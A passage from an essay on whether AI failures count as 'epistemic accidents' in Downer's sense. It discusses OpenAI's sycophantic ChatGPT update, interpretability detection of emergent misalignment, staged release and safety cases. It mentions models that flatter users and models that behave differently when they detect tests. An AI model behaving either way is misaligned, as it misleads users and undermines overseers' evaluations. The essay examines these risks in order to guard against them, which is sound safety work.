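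Shared errors are also quick to correct. OpenAI reduced much of the harm on the Sunday night by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, whereas an airline would need months to replace the rivets in a fleet. Recurrence is therefore less of a threat than it is with aircraft, provided that somebody notices the error and the damage is reversible.

### Developers who know that they do not know

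The most serious doubt about applying Downer's concept to AI is that AI developers openly admit their ignorance. The engineers Downer describes thought they understood the 737's skin, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers should argue that their most advanced models are safe, says that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of more dangerous future systems. A developer who knows this and releases such a system anyway does not have a well-grounded belief that it is safe. If the system then causes a disaster, the disaster comes from a known gap in knowledge, and the developer could have avoided it by waiting.

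A defender of the comparison could reply that people often have good grounds for trusting things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. They knew from experience what it did and roughly how often it caused harm. Likewise, a developer who does not know why a model answers as it does may have tested it on a million medical questions and have good grounds for thinking it answers them well. If that belief proved false because of a factor nobody had reason to consider, a resulting accident could be epistemic.

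This reply works only for modest beliefs. The developer has no theory to rely on, only observed behaviour, so its grounds extend only to situations like the ones observed. They are good grounds for trusting an old model in a familiar use, but poor ones for trusting a new model with new abilities, especially if it can recognize the tests.

AI failures can therefore meet the definition, but many of the most worrying ones would not. This should not reassure anyone, because developers who know they do not understand a model have more reason to expect surprises than Boeing's engineers had, and less excuse when one happens.

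### Interpretability, staged release and safety cases

Researchers hope to reduce this ignorance through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Work on emergent misalignment provides some of the better evidence that this can help. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from well-behaved ones by how active the toxic persona feature was, and its activity sometimes rose before their ordinary tests showed any misbehaviour. They propose using such features as an early warning.

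A new crack detector may find damage that nobody could see before, but an inspector still has to know what sort of damage to look for. Similarly, Wang's group identified the feature by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned with one that was not. Nobody yet knows whether the same method would reveal a form of misbehaviour that has never been observed. The method is probably still worth using, because it fails for different reasons than a test that relies on the model's answers.

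Developers can also release a model in stages, so that a mistake reaches few people at first. After the sycophancy problem, OpenAI said that it would sometimes add an early phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it. If 10,000 people try a model and nobody encounters a certain fault, developers can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than about one user in 3,300. Such a trial does little to rule out rare disasters, but it would reveal a common fault like sycophancy if someone was looking for it. OpenAI had already tried the April update on a small group, but it measured whether they liked the model, and a larger group would probably have liked it too.

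OpenAI dealt with this more directly when it also promised to block a release for poor behaviour even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Outsiders could easily check whether the company has kept this promise if it published the doubts testers raised before each release and what it did about them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have written them for years. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on the assurance of systems such as flight controls and begin by asking what the system is. This is harder than it sounds for AI, because a chatbot consists of a model, its standing instructions, any memory of earlier conversations and the people who use it. OpenAI found cases in which memory made the sycophancy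 worse.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to turn doubts about the individual claims in a safety case into a level of confidence in its conclusion. The arithmetic is sobering. If a case depends on 20 claims, each 99 percent likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all of them are true is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

One type of safety case is an argument that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm. The argument assumes that tests have revealed everything the model can do, so it is much weaker if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

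Safety cases are still subject to Downer's problem, because developers can only include the doubts they have thought of. But they require a developer to write down, before anything goes wrong, what it believes and why. That record would make it far easier to decide afterwards whether a false belief had been reasonable, which was very difficult after the Flight 243 accident. OpenAI's account of the April update is useful for the same reason, but the company wrote it after the event and chose what to include.

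Macrae wants the industry to go further and copy aviation's methods of investigation. He recommends recorders like an aircraft's black box, shared data on near misses, and independent investigators who aim to learn from failures rather than assign blame. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extends his framework to AI in healthcare and examines both what causes surprises and what helps organizations cope with them. His proposals would let developers learn more from each failure, but they would take time to carry out, and a year-long investigation is less useful if the company has replaced the model five times before it ends.
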